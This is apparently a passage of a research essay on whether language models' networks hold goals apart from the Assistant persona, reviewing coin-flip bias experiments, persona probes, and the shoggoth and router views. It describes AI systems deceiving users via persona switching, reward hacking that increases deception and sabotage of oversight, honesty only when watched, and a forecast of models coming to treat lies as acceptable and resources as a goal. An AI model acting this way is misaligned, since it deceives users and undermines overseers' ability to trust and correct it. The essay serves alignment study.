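Marks and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the coin-flip result. The network itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. The Assistant's traits may instead leak into all the text the network writes, although only the Assistant has goals, which is compatible with the operating system view that the network has no agency of its own. Or the network may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, much as a reader of detective novels expects the detective to solve the case. Dumas, in a short LessWrong post, suggests that the persona depends on the simulator but also has some power over it.

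Nguyen's results don't show whether the bias comes from leaking traits or from the network's own preferences. The bias appears late in the network, in roughly the last quarter of the layers in the Qwen models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, fine-tuning removed about half of the bias, even though it was restricted to a single direction in each part of the network it adjusted. Either source could explain a bias that is so easy to change.

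Nguyen proposes training models into several distinct characters and checking whether the bias changes to match each one. For example, a model trained as Machiavelli might predict coin flips that favour Machiavelli's aims, even in a user's message that never mentions him. This would be an easy and fairly direct way to test whether a character's preferences spread beyond the role, which the belief tests do not measure. However, a network whose own preferences had changed during the training would give the same result, so the test could not rule out that explanation.

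*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence against the idea that every persona has the Assistant's preferences underneath, which is one version of the idea that the network has its own preferences. The researchers trained a probe to read one persona's preferences among tasks from the model's activations, then applied it to a different persona. If the probe were detecting an underlying Assistant, its readings should have leaned toward the Assistant's preferences. In 28 of 30 pairings, the readings were closer to the preferences of the persona used to train the probe, with average correlations of 0.67 for that persona and 0.38 for the Assistant. But a probe trained on personas' preferences could easily miss a goal unrelated to any persona.

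### The shoggoth and the router

In the "masked shoggoth" view, the network is an agent with goals unrelated to any persona, and it plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Marks and colleagues compare it to an actor playing Hamlet who makes the character argue for higher actors' salaries, though the network's psychology need not be human. In a sufficiently unfamiliar situation, the network might stop playing the Assistant and openly pursue its own goals. If so, even perfect knowledge of the Assistant would not be enough to predict the system's behavior.

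The "router" view gives the network a more limited role. Post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects which persona speaks, and the selection can serve a goal that none of the personas has. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The mechanism might learn to switch personas whenever a user loses interest. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas cares about it.

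Models already change character with context. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position along the Assistant Axis depended most strongly on the latest user message. Well-defined tasks and technical questions kept the model close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's nature moved it away. A router would only need to connect changes like these to a reward.

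Marks and colleagues also describe how a router could deceive users without any character lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would mislead the user even though Bob honestly doesn't know.

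The tests behind the existing null results would not detect such a goal, because they compare a model with a particular character, and a router's goal does not belong to any character. Marks and colleagues expect a router to be simple and its goal to be predictable from training, so a tester might do better to start from what developers reward.

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training is scored, is a possible example. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without making models broadly misaligned. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast episode with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in models works through personas, but thinks reward hacking may reflect a motivation to maximise reward that is not fully part of the Assistant.

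### More post-training, and which kind

Marks and colleagues have two main reasons to expect that personas explain most of a model's behaviour. One is that post-training mainly draws out abilities that the base model already has. They expect this reason to weaken as post-training grows, because more training gives a network more opportunity to learn something new. Even now, the evidence for it is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in pretraining text. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities from scratch.

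Their other reason is that adapting a familiar character is a simple way to produce the behaviour that developers reward. More training need not weaken this reason, as long as a person could plausibly behave in the way being rewarded. The reason might no longer hold for a model that works directly with industrial sensor data or runs hundreds of factories. On the other hand, text about earlier AI assistants gives each new model a more detailed AI character to build on.

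Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona account held up during 2025. This is some evidence for the second reason, but it comes from people who had found the account useful for years.

Nguyen's tests of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct are more precise, because its developers published the model as it stood after each stage of training. The coin-flip bias appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then left the bias unchanged in one prompt format and increased it in another. A related reasoning model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same sequence of stages but never developed the bias. The Think model's preference data was ranked by quality of reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's consisted of ranked chat responses.

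*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* likewise found that preference optimisation changed persona traits most and that reinforcement learning added little. The kind of post-training may therefore matter as much as the amount. Training on conduct seems to spread the Assistant's preferences to text outside the Assistant's turns much more than training on problem-solving does. But if training on problems created a new goal, such as making a program pass its tests by any means, a coin flip between harmless and harmful tasks would probably not reveal it. OLMo's reinforcement learning was probably also modest compared with that of the strongest commercial models.

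### Whether reinforcement learning makes models ruthless

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an online essay from February 2026 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), makes an especially strong claim about what reinforcement learning could do. It argues that an AI can accomplish impressive things in only two practical ways, by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals, which the essay calls consequentialism. According to the essay, consequentialism makes an AI ruthless by default, while imitating people who are not ruthless does not. For instance, a system trained not to lie may learn only to avoid being caught lying.

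The author thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, which is consistent with the null results on those models, but doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what humans have written. Suppose someone sealed millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and the models developed new sciences. They would have needed some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, and the author thinks continual training toward that standard would gradually dilute what they had learned from people. The author expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, but thinks a language model that somehow became superintelligent would be ruthless too.

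If imitation accounts for N training updates and later learning for M, imitation's share of the updates is N / (N + M), which approaches zero as M grows. One commenter under the essay suggested continuing character training throughout. If character training made up a constant fraction c of the later updates, its share would approach c instead of zero. The commenter gave this approach a more than 50% chance of producing "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. The commenter also pointed out that people, too, interpret new experiences in light of the values they already hold.

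However, the share of updates spent on one kind of training doesn't measure its influence on the model. If 20% of updates taught honesty and the other 80% rewarded successful deception, the model might learn to be honest only when someone was checking. Another commenter noted that reinforcement learning is a growing part of training, so studies that credit most abilities to pretraining may soon be out of date.

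*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that even if a language model has a decent persona today, it would not learn and grow as a human does, so it might not arrive at the values that humans would reach as they became more intelligent.

### A persona that training distorts

According to *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, weak reinforcement learning may look like selecting a persona, but under strong reinforcement learning "the persona frame completely breaks". The essay leaves open where the transition occurs.

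A comment under the persona selection post describes a more gradual change, based on the scenario in *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI development. In the scenario, developers first succeed in training a model to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Longer training on difficult tasks then distorts that character instead of replacing it with another. The model's concept of honesty loosens to allow convenient phrasing, and the model comes to treat a lie as acceptable if a task requires it. The model at first gathers resources to help users, but working out how they help users each time takes computation, so training gradually removes that step and leaves resources as a goal in their own right.

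The commenter thinks the distinction between the Assistant and the network is breaking down by this stage. A co-author of the post asked whether something descended from the Assistant would remain but look less and less like any persona in the training text, much as mammals' forelimbs have diverged from those of their common ancestor. The commenter agreed.

If this prediction is right, the null results would have little bearing on heavily trained models, even if all of them were correct. The results depend on a distinction between the network and the character it plays, and long training would have removed that distinction for the Assistant. Researchers would then learn more by tracking how the Assistant's goals change across training checkpoints than by testing whether a larger model shares Darwin's beliefs.
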